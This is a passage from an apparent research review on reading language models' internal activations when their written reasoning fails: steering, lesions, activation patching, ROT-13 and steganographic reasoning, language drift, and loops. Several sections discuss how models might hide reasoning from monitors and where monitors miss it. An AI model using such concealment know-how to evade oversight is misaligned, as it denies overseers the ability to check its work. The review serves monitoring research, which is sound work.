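The evidence for this is thin. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in fifteen, and this was the largest drop among six vectors. A vector meant to encourage concealment lowered the figure only to 80 per cent. The effect did not carry over to everyday choices between two options, such as which flight to book, where the share of visible influences went from 34 to 38 per cent. In a third setting, with hard multiple-choice questions, the judge found the influence in only 5 per cent of cases even without steering, which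 left almost no room for a drop. Duzan and Stickland call their work an early exploration. Their results make it plausible that changing a model's activations can make its reasoning uninformative, and a larger experiment could settle this.

### What lesion studies leave out

Other researchers damage models instead of steering them. They set some of a model's weights or attention outputs to zero, which they call a lesion, and compare the resulting text with the speech of people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. These studies describe broken output in far more detail than the steering studies do, but they reveal much less about what the model still represents internally.

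In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters, one component and layer at a time. They collected 112,426 outputs, and a judge model marked each one for symptoms such as repetition, invented words and unclear meaning. Damage to feed-forward components tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention affected fluency and word forms more. Larger models needed more damage to show symptoms, and disabling a component in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms.

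Their comparison with undamaged models shows the risk of inferring damage from text. On the tasks that asked for connected prose, a group of symptoms (repetition, stock phrases and straying off topic) had an average rate of 33.4 per cent in lesioned models and 32.3 per cent in undamaged ones. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which encourages repetition in small models. Most of this broken output therefore had little to do with the lesions.

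The symptom scores come from the text alone. In a short appendix, Roll and colleagues also applied coarse linear probes to the model's internal states and found that the results changed by less than 2 per cent after lesions. They interpret this as evidence that lesions don't erase the features these probes detect. This is the closest the study comes to testing what survives, but they didn't check whether the answer to the question in the prompt was among those features.

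*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses both lesions and steering on 11 models. Its search method switches off attention heads until a classifier labels the model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, as aphasic. With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me," but still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story. That answer is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because a model can easily say yes without knowing the story and because the researchers selected for this answer. If the intact model said it knew the story, they kept a lesioned model's retelling only if that model said so too.

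The study's other tests suggest that the lesions damaged more than expression. The lesioned models got a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, down from 8.5 before the lesions. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89 nats, which cuts the probability to about 41 per cent of its earlier value. The models clearly kept some ability, but these tests also rely on the models' answers, so they can't distinguish lost information from information the models could no longer express.

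When the researchers restored the missing heads only while the model read the prompt, 53 of 54 lesions stopped producing the targeted kind of speech. This suggests that some of the loss happened before the model wrote anything. If the damage is mostly in how the model reads the question, the information behind its broken answer may be incomplete from the start.

A researcher could test this directly by training a probe on healthy runs and using it to look for the answer in the activations of a run whose text has broken down. The researcher could then copy those activations into another run to see whether they still produce the answer. Patching studies have done something like this for reasoning that failed without steering, but the lesion studies have examined only the text or used coarse probes.

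### From disturbed models to undisturbed ones

The register edit shows that a model can print one value while using another, but not how often this happens without intervention. Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write down its state, found where it held the phase, and designed the edit to change only that phase. In an unedited model, a similar mismatch would need another cause, such as training or a misleading prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether such causes exist.

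The more forceful methods push a model further from its normal operation. Roll and colleagues warn that zeroing weights can create states unlike those that occurred in training, and adding a vector 77 times the size of a natural change carries the same risk. The experiments are also biased because the researcher usually starts with a question the model can answer and then disrupts the model, so there is good reason to expect the relevant knowledge is still somewhere inside it. A model that produces gibberish in ordinary use may never have had the answer.

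Artificial disturbance is better suited to testing monitors, because the researcher knows what changed, at which layer and by how much. A monitor that misses a vector dozens of times larger than a natural change will probably miss the natural change too, so failures are more informative than successes. Catching the large vector doesn't show that the monitor would catch the smaller change.

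## Correct answers recovered from failed reasoning

Models also get things wrong when nobody has steered or damaged them. If the activations behind a wrong solution still held the right answer, an overseer who read only the text would miss it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested a model on a set of maths problems by moving one state vector at a time. They recovered correct answers to more than 99 per cent of the problems, including nearly all those the model had got wrong in writing, though that figure depends heavily on how they counted.

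### Moving one state into another run

The problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems with 1,319 test questions. Mehrafarin and colleagues ran two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on every question with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number.

The researchers saved the model's state at every token of each written solution, at every second layer and the last one. In the direct-answer run, they then replaced the state at the prompt's final token with one saved state from the same layer. The later layers processed this patch, and the model wrote up to 400 tokens as usual. The researchers repeated this for every saved state and counted a patch as successful if the last number in the output was the correct answer.

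| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Of the Llama solutions that supplied the states, 211 ended in a wrong answer, and for all but six of these, at least one patch recovered the right answer. One of these problems asks how many days 720 grams of food will last three cats that eat 60 grams each, twice a day. Llama's solution left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. The researchers took the state at the word "need", near the start of that solution, and patched it into the direct run. The model then divided 720 by 360 and gave the correct answer, 2 days.

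### Thousands of tries per problem

The bottom row of the table counts a problem as recovered if any patch works. Llama's solutions average about 170 tokens, and the researchers patched about 16 layers, so each problem got roughly 2,700 tries. If n tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 independent tries has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.3 per cent. With 2,700 tries, a success rate of 0.17 per cent is enough to bring that chance to 99 per cent.

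Real patches are not independent, because neighbouring states hold much the same content and a model that misreads a question may misread it under every patch. If all the patches on a problem succeeded or failed together, 1,000 tries would be no more likely to succeed than one, and the figure would stay at 0.5 per cent. The headline figure doesn't show where the true inflation lies between these extremes.

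Some of the successes may be accidents. In another published example, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, in packs of five that cost $3. He needs 20 candles, so he pays $12. The patched run wrote only "12", which counts as a recovery, but 12 is also the older son's age, given in the question. Heimersheim and Nanda advise caution with all-or-nothing measures in patching experiments, and exact match with the answer is such a measure.

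The share of patches that succeed is a better guide than whether any of them does. For Llama's wrong solutions, this share averaged 12.6 per cent, with a median of 8.1. Both figures are far above the fractions of a per cent that would be enough to produce the headline result, so repeated tries can't be the whole explanation. When one correct and one wrong solution were picked at random, the correct one had the higher share about 82 per cent of the time.

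Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. On 100 problems, they replaced the state in each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the correct answer in 20.7 per cent of cases. When the replacement kept part of the original direction (a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), 67 per cent still worked. The content of the state therefore matters for most successful patches.

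This control doesn't make the 99.5 per cent score convincing, however. Random vectors succeeded in roughly a fifth of 65,000 cases, which is about 13,500 successes, or 135 per problem. If those are spread fairly evenly, random vectors would also recover nearly every problem at least once. The researchers left out patches that had originally failed, because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. That makes sense for testing whether content matters, but readers need to know about those chance successes to judge an any-patch score. A fair baseline would use random vectors, or repeated sampling of direct answers, with the same 2,700 tries.

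*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, used the same kind of score. It tested questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which models sometimes get wrong even though they can answer each part separately. The researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer, but a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The researchers say that this is not a practical way to get answers, because only some pairs work. They think copying the state back gives the model more layers in which to finish the computation, and they don't claim that the answer was already there.

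### Solving the problem afresh

Something similar may happen in the maths experiment, because the direct-answer run contains the whole question. A patched state need not hold the answer. It could simply switch the model from answering at once to working the problem out, which it usually does well. Llama's success rate depended strongly on what it wrote after the patch:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Share with the correct answer |
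|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| The answer only | 10.8% |

When the patched run gave only an answer, it was right about as often as the unpatched direct run (8.7 per cent). This comparison is loose because the patches that led to short answers are not a random selection, but it suggests that the states do not usually contain the finished answer.

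Early states worked more often than late ones, which also points to a fresh attempt, because the model has written down almost none of the calculation at the start of a solution. Patches from the first quarter of Llama's solutions succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0 per cent, whereas later states should work better if the states stored progress towards the answer. States at verbs did better than states at the results of calculations (41.8 versus 19.2 per cent). The best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter recovered up to 80 per cent of problems when the model had room to write, while no single combination from the later quarters recovered more than 24 per cent.

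Some late states probably carry the answer. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens of output, patches from the last quarter recovered correct answers to the most problems, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) strengthened one sparse-autoencoder latent at the first generation step. They used the same latent for every question, so the change couldn't contain any particular answer. Llama 3.1 8B's direct-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5 to 73.3 per cent, and its average output grew from 17 tokens to 83. A general increase in reasoning could therefore explain much of the improvement from patching. It could also explain many recoveries from wrong solutions, since a model that solves about 85 per cent of these problems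 will often succeed on a second attempt.

Patching in a state from a different problem's solution would help test this. That state would still push the model towards reasoning without giving it the answer, although it might bring in the other problem's numbers. Tools that translate activations into words have a similar weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on existing tests, the translating model gained nothing from the activations that it couldn't get from the original input.

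### Predicting which states will work

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the experiment to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions. They call a state "recovering" if patching it in gives the correct answer and "failed" if it doesn't. On average, 17 per cent of Llama's states and 28 per cent of Qwen's were recovering. Linear probes could tell the two groups apart, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen on questions outside their training set. When the researchers trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, the averages fell to 0.66 and 0.63.

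The probes beat control tasks that rule out position as the whole explanation, but they may still be detecting easy questions. Each AUROC pools the states from all of a task's questions, and an easy question has far more recovering states than a hard one. A probe that detected only question difficulty would therefore score above 0.5, but it wouldn't help choose between the states of one solution. The control that shuffles labels within a position doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between a question and its success rate.

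Mehrafarin and Konstas then used the two groups to build a direction for each question. They averaged the question's recovering states (c⁺) and its failed states (c⁻) at one late layer and combined them:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the final state of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same.

| Average accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
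|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Each question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| One direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% |

Given a separate direction for each question, the model wrote about 19 tokens on average, roughly a tenth as many as when it reasoned step by step. Of the questions each model got wrong under both ordinary prompts, the directions produced the right answer to 64 per cent for Llama and 70 per cent for Qwen.

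These numbers are weaker evidence of hidden answers than they appear, because the researchers needed the correct answers to build the directions. They sorted the states by whether each one led to the correct answer for that question, so d is partly an average of states selected for producing that answer. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses from a fixed set of options, and averaging the states that make it write "B" may give a vector that does little more than make it write "B".

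GSM8K is a harder test because the answer can be any number. The directions roughly matched written reasoning there for Llama (86 versus 85 per cent) but fell short of it for Qwen (83 versus 90 per cent). A useful control would be to build a direction for a wrong answer in the same way. If that direction worked equally well, the results would show how easily one vector can determine an answer but would be very little evidence of what the model knew.

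### About to be written, or already settled

A model's internal state may also contain an answer only because the model is about to write it. To distinguish this from a settled final answer, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers and examined solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. They trained two probes on the state at the token just before the first wrong name, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

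For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 23.4 per cent, and the second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 18.6 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. In the Qwen model, the final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer to 39.3 per cent at four tokens and 85.7 per cent at one.

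The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0 points. The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task, position and type of probe. The researchers tried a matched comparison, but some probes didn't train properly, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

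On the 102 exam questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe gave the model's wrong choice 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct option 11.5 per cent. The researchers had trained the probe on the model's choices, so this doesn't mean that the correct option was absent from the model's internal states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used separate probes for the correct option and the chosen option in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes could read both options from the internal states, and the two sometimes differed, though the probe for the correct option may have learned to do part of the task itself.

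Han and colleagues also swapped states within a solution, replacing the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no swap. The test was exploratory, but it shows that a patch can control the next word while rarely changing the final answer. If a model writes "18" immediately after being patched on a maths problem, the patch may have transferred only the number that the solution was about to mention.

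### Answers that need a first token

Simple factual questions provide better evidence of unexpressed knowledge, and gathering it doesn't require reading the model's activations. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

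The cue itself reveals part of the answer. Anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To allow for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct start with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. The four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This modest preference suggests that the models contained some information about the answer beyond the hint.

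The models could also reach many of these answers by reasoning. For 77 per cent of the errors that the cue corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 sampled chains of thought gave the right answer, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. Here too, one right answer among many tries counts as a success, but with 16 tries instead of 2,700.

Finding the correct start without knowing the answer was much harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and used the model's own scores to choose among the results. This helped little, because the model usually continued its original wrong start more confidently than the correct one.

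### Without the answer key

Patching mainly addresses the second of the four questions that evidence of hidden information must answer, which is whether a reader of limited power can extract the information. Here the reader is the model itself, and its input also includes the question, so a successful patch doesn't establish that the answer was present in the state. It also doesn't show that the original run used the information, since that run ended in a wrong answer. Finally, an arithmetic error matters to an overseer mostly if the model made it on purpose, and these experiments don't test that.

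An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can't pick out the patches that work. A patch chosen at random from one of Llama's wrong solutions gives the correct answer about one time in eight. Patching at the best fixed position and layer requires no answer key once someone has found them, but its accuracy is 80 per cent, lower than the 84.6 per cent Llama reaches by writing out its reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, and accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers. An overseer could take a vote among all the patches or let a probe choose one, but neither study reports how well that works. Liu's majority vote over ten ordinary samples raised accuracy without using activations.

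A warning that an answer is probably wrong would be useful even without the right answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in the usual setting, where a model writes its own answer, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted whether it was correct at least as well as probes on the activations. The paper also used a puzzle about an ant moving on a grid, in which the proposed answer alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, a probe reached 0.70 and the model's own output scores reached 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe's advantage was small (0.58 versus 0.54).

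The lack of an answer key matters most when an overseer is looking for bad intent. Someone who tried thousands of patches until one made the model admit to sabotage would probably get an admission from an innocent model too. The overseer would therefore have to decide in advance which state to patch, and measure how often the same patch makes innocent models admit to sabotage.

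## Reading a model that reasons in a cipher

The failed maths solutions were in English, so a reader could look for the mistake, which isn't possible when a model reasons in code. If the model's activations are still readable, internal monitoring has a clear advantage. Fang and Marks's cipher experiment tests this directly, though how far the result extends depends on what sort of code a model uses.

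### Three kinds of encoded reasoning

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes three forms that encoded reasoning could take. In linguistic drift, the model develops its own language, and its reasoning looks like text in a foreign language. In steganography, the reasoning reads like ordinary text about the task, but small choices, such as which synonym to use, carry a second meaning. In alien reasoning, the model works with concepts that people don't have. Schulz compares reading it to reading a proof in abstract mathematics as a layperson, where the words may be familiar but no simple translation exists.

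Readers can see that a fully drifted language is broken, but steganography looks like normal text. Alien reasoning falls somewhere between, since readers would notice that they couldn't follow it but might not be able to tell it from nonsense. Mild drift can also pass for normal text. In one example from *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), a model's solution to a word problem described the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

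Which form appears may depend on how the model is trained. Schulz expects drift if developers reward only correct answers or short reasoning, and steganography if they penalise whatever a monitor finds suspicious or incomprehensible. He thinks alien reasoning would probably appear only in very capable models, once human concepts start to limit them.

### Training a model to reason in ROT-13

Fang and Marks first tried asking models to reason in ROT-13. Four open-weight models couldn't do it legibly, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but its weights are not public, so the researchers had no access to its activations.

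They therefore trained their DeepSeek model on its own responses to prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations, after converting only the reasoning to ROT-13. The training used about 85,500 examples and took 25 hours on five GPUs. It adjusted the model through a small set of added weights and left the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into words, unchanged.

The test had 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. To answer, the model had to identify the person and then the state. Its cipher text named the right person in 73.5 per cent of cases and the right state in 83.7 per cent, and its final answer was correct in 72 per cent. The model often misspelled words in the cipher, so the researchers accepted a name if the number of letter changes needed to correct it was at most a quarter of its length.

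The 72 per cent figure is approximate because the answer key contains several mistakes. It lists Ken Kesey under Oregon, though he was born in Colorado, and Elizabeth Blackwell under New York, though she was born in England. These errors don't affect the decoding results, which compare each reading with what the model wrote.

It is less clear whether the model needed its cipher text. Correct answers were more closely associated with a correctly spelled state than with a correctly spelled person, as one would expect if the model read the state back from its own text. But an easy question would also tend to produce both a correct state and a correct answer. A more direct test would have been to remove the cipher text and check whether the answers got worse.

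### From cipher text to English

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens at every token of the cipher text to read the reasoning without the key. The logit lens converts a layer's internal state into probabilities for words. They measured the probability each layer gave to the English translation of the word the model was writing. This probability was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58 of 80.

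For example, the model writes the name "Roosevelt" as "Ebbfriryg". The tokeniser has few ready-made pieces for such strings, so it splits them into fragments, and the lens gives a reading at each one. The table lists the lens's readings for one phrase of the model's reasoning that contains the name, with immediate repeats removed.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| What the model wrote | jurer Gurbqber Ebbfriryg jnf obea |
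| Lens at layer 40 | where Mr t Ung ed pite inton ington velt Rough born |
| Lens at layer 60 | where TR Theodore ed ore Roosevelt TR was born |
| Lens at layer 58, confident readings only | where Roosevelt was born |

At layer 40, the lens shows only "velt" from the name, along with "Rough", which may come from the Rough Riders, Roosevelt's cavalry regiment. By layer 60, it shows the full name and his initials, "TR". Neither "Rough" nor "TR" is a transcription of the cipher, so the lens seems to pick up the model's associations with Roosevelt as well as the word the model is about to spell.

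The last row keeps only tokens whose score at layer 58 passed a threshold. This removes most of the stray tokens, but also the first name. Averaging the scores over layers 54 to 62 was barely better than using layer 58 alone.

A list of words is still hard to read, so the researchers gave it to a small model, Llama-8B, described it as a corrupted transcript and asked for a readable version. A larger model, Llama-70B, then scored the result's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Versions based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40, and applying the confidence threshold raised the scores further.

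Fang and Marks used two baselines: the score for transcripts from two unrelated questions, and the score for the raw cipher text. The first is useful because all the transcripts follow the same pattern, so even unrelated ones have something in common. A harder baseline to beat would have been a reconstruction written by a model given only the question and the visible answer. Anyone who knows that the question was about the president of 1905 and that the answer was "Albany" can guess most of the reasoning in between. If that reconstruction scored equally well, the high scores would be weak evidence about what the activations contain. The word-by-word readings are better evidence, since a guess from the answer wouldn't match the text at each position.

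### What the rewriting step adds

The English version can contain things the model never wrote. One question was about the US secretary of state in 2009, and the model correctly named Hillary Clinton, serving under Barack Obama, in its reasoning. But the lens produced "Cond" several times next to the year. From this, Llama-8B wrote that Condoleezza Rice held the post in 2009 under George W. Bush, then switched to Clinton halfway through without explanation.

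Condoleezza Rice was Clinton's predecessor and left office in January 2009, so "Cond" is unlikely to be random noise. The larger model may have represented Rice as a candidate without mentioning her, in which case the lens revealed something that even the deciphered text left out. "Cond" may also reflect a passing association that had no effect on the answer. The lens can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the rewritten version hides the uncertainty by presenting the fragment as a conclusion.

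In another example, the model reasoned that the astronaut Sally Ride was born in California, whose capital is Sacramento. The rewritten version added a birth year and wrongly placed her birth in Sacramento. An overseer looking for evidence of wrongdoing would have to check sentences like these against the raw lens output, especially any that name a person or state an intention.

### Why the middle layers stay in English

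The method works because the model still represents its reasoning much as it did before and converts it to cipher late in the computation. Earlier research found that the middle layers of multilingual models similarly represent several languages in a form close to the model's dominant language.

A second experiment by Fang and Marks supports this explanation. They recorded the model's activations for a name in plain English, such as "Sally Ride", subtracted the activations for random words, and used the result as a probe. During the cipher text, the probe matched the model's activations most closely where the model was writing that name in code. The contrast with an unrelated name was greatest around layer 20, many layers before the lens could read the words. An overseer can use this probe without knowing the cipher, but has to decide in advance which name or concept to look for.

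The training method made this outcome likely. The examples were exact translations of what the model would have written anyway, and the added weights could make only limited changes. The easiest solution was probably to leave the reasoning unchanged and change the spelling at the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their method may have favoured such a solution. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds more generally that the interpretability of a deliberately trained test model depends strongly on the training method.

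ROT-13 is also unusually convenient for the lens because every cipher word has exactly one English counterpart in the same place, so each position has a right answer. If one invented symbol stood for a whole step of an argument, no single English word would be correct. The lens would still produce the nearest words, and a rewriting model might turn them into fluent but wrong sentences.

### Codes that arise from reinforcement learning

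Nobody is likely to train a commercial model on ROT-13. If encoded reasoning appears in practice, it will more likely come from reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards correct answers and the model finds its own way to reach them. Sullivan and Koller studied how this affects the language of a model's reasoning. They define drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output:

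drift = average over prompts x of KL(human text given x ‖ model text given x)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to what a person would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit if the reward depends only on the final answer, because the reasoning text can change in any way that leaves the answers intact. Training on example texts, as in the ROT-13 study, limits drift because the model has to keep matching the examples.

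They also prove that capping drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that improving monitorability therefore lowers performance. The theorem doesn't show this much, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that stops giving the wrong answers people often give has drifted, even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning.

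The experiments used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the GSM8K maths problems. The researchers trained each model five times on worked solutions and five times by reinforcement learning. Other small models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For the Llama and Gemma models, the readers did worse on reasoning from reinforcement learning than on reasoning from training on worked solutions, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen.

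Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was. The untrained Qwen model already solved about 61 per cent of the problems and mostly needed to learn to stop after answering, while the Llama model solved about 8 per cent and had to learn more. This fits their hypothesis, but three models are too few to rule out other explanations. The worked solutions also share a tidy format, which may have made the reasoning of models trained on them easier to follow.

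Llama and Gemma again did worse on reasoning from reinforcement learning when the readers were other training runs of the same model. The runs seem to have drifted in different directions, so another run of the monitored model may be poor at interpreting its reasoning. The drift in these small models was mild, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites stronger evidence from other researchers, who used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in abstract languages that people can't interpret.

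Sullivan and Koller examined only the text, so their results leave open whether the middle layers of a drifted model stay close to English. *MIRAGE* (2026) used activations to test a wider range of encodings, but only to detect that a text was encoded, not to recover its meaning. It trained probes on eight families of encoding and tested them on a ninth. The average AUROC was at least 0.997 for seven of the eight models. The probes scored a perfect 1.000 on mechanical ciphers in every model, but a simple text filter could also catch most of those. The remaining model, Mistral-7B, averaged 0.975 and fell to 0.762 in one run on meaning hidden in a paraphrased story, the kind of encoding a reader would be most likely to miss.

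### Odd words in deployed models

Some commercial models already reason in strange language. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5's reasoning contained words with no apparent connection to the task, such as "marinade", and passages made up of fragments such as "Ear illusions." An evaluation of OpenAI's earlier o3 model found a similar private dialect. Milder versions appear in ordinary output. Sullivan and Koller quote a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

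It is unclear whether the strangest words contribute to the model's reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of the reasoning considerably reduced performance. That suggests the models used those parts, but removing them can also disrupt the rest of the text. A monitor can ignore "marinade" if it is only a verbal habit, but ignoring it could mean missing a step in the reasoning if the word stands for something.

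Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post, also disagreed about the trend. One suggested that models newer than o3 write this way less often or not at all. Another replied that published samples from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's. OpenAI publishes few full transcripts, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

### How well models reason in code

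Newer models have much more control over the form of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a model had to solve a problem while following an instruction about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra alternated capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation ("SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY"), but the text was still readable.

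It is easier for a model to write in an unusual format than to reason in it. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week project, required Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason in rhyme, in short words or with a small vocabulary. They did better than with no reasoning, but the researchers doubt that the models did their reasoning in the constrained text, and suspect that writing almost anything helps by giving a model more computation. When they trained a small model to reason in emojis, it learned to repeat the emojis from its instructions instead of inventing a language. Pressure to be brief produced abbreviations, such as single letters for names, which a reader could still follow. Good performance alongside strange text therefore does not by itself show that the text encodes the reasoning.

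Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that models readily learn to reason in an openly illegible form but struggle to learn to hide working reasoning inside innocent text, except on a task that made hiding especially convenient. Even with open codes, GPT-5.5 was the only model they tested by prompting that did better than when it answered directly.

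OpenAI likewise found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. In one test, Astra had to solve a maths problem secretly while working on something else, and a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected this. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, objects that the monitor was looking specifically for maths, which is particularly hard to do without writing it down. The result is good evidence about long calculations but weaker evidence about short plans that a monitor isn't looking for.

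### What the activations add

For ROT-13, reading the model's internal states adds almost nothing in practice, because an overseer can block the text or decode it. Many language models can decode it too. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026), Sweigart found that even chat models that answer without extended reasoning could understand a sentence in ROT-13. One service's safety filter responded to the cipher by pausing the chat.

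The monitor has to be capable enough to read the cipher. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested the models underlying two small safety classifiers and found that they could decode almost no text in ROT-13 or Base64, another common encoding. A developer who uses such a classifier as the first check would therefore need a separate filter for text it can't read.

Steganography calls for a different test, because there is nothing visible to block. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, reword the reasoning while keeping its plain meaning, then check whether the model still gives the same answer. If p is the answer's probability with the original reasoning and q is its probability with the reworded version, the score is

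(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p)

A score near zero means the wording didn't matter. If rewording cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about −0.84, which suggests the answer depended on something other than the ordinary meaning. Liu and colleagues report that the test identified models they had trained to reason with a codebook. The test requires running the model again but not reading its activations. A bad paraphrase could also lower the score, so a single low score doesn't prove the model used a code.

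Blocking can prevent an action, but it doesn't tell an investigator what the model was trying to do. If useful models drift often, developers may be reluctant to stop every run that looks strange. Training the strangeness away may reduce performance, as DeepSeek found when it rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language. According to Schulz, it could also replace an obvious code with one that nobody notices.

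The internal reading would be most valuable for a code that has no known key and that other models can't translate. But for such a code, there is also the least reason to assume that the middle layers still point to English words. This is hard to test because, without a key, there is no true text to grade the reading against. A researcher could instead check whether the reading predicts the model's next action, such as which file it opens, better than a capable monitor can from the coded text and earlier actions.

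## Models caught in loops and repeated wrong tokens

A model caught in a token loop repeats the same words, sentences or failed attempts, sometimes until it hits its length limit. Its text is readable but it makes no progress, whereas a model reasoning in ROT-13 still makes progress, even if its reader can't follow it. Anyone reading the looping output can see that the run has failed, but it is harder to tell whether the model still represents the task, or even the right answer, while it repeats itself.

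The looped language models in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) run a block of middle layers several times before predicting each token. This repetition is part of the design and happens inside the model, so the text need not repeat as it does when a model is caught in a loop.

### How a loop keeps itself going

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. When the software always took the most likely next token (greedy decoding), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 per cent.

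At the start of a loop, the model's next-token probabilities look fairly normal. Each repetition raises the probability that the model will repeat the text again, so the longer a loop runs, the harder it is to leave.

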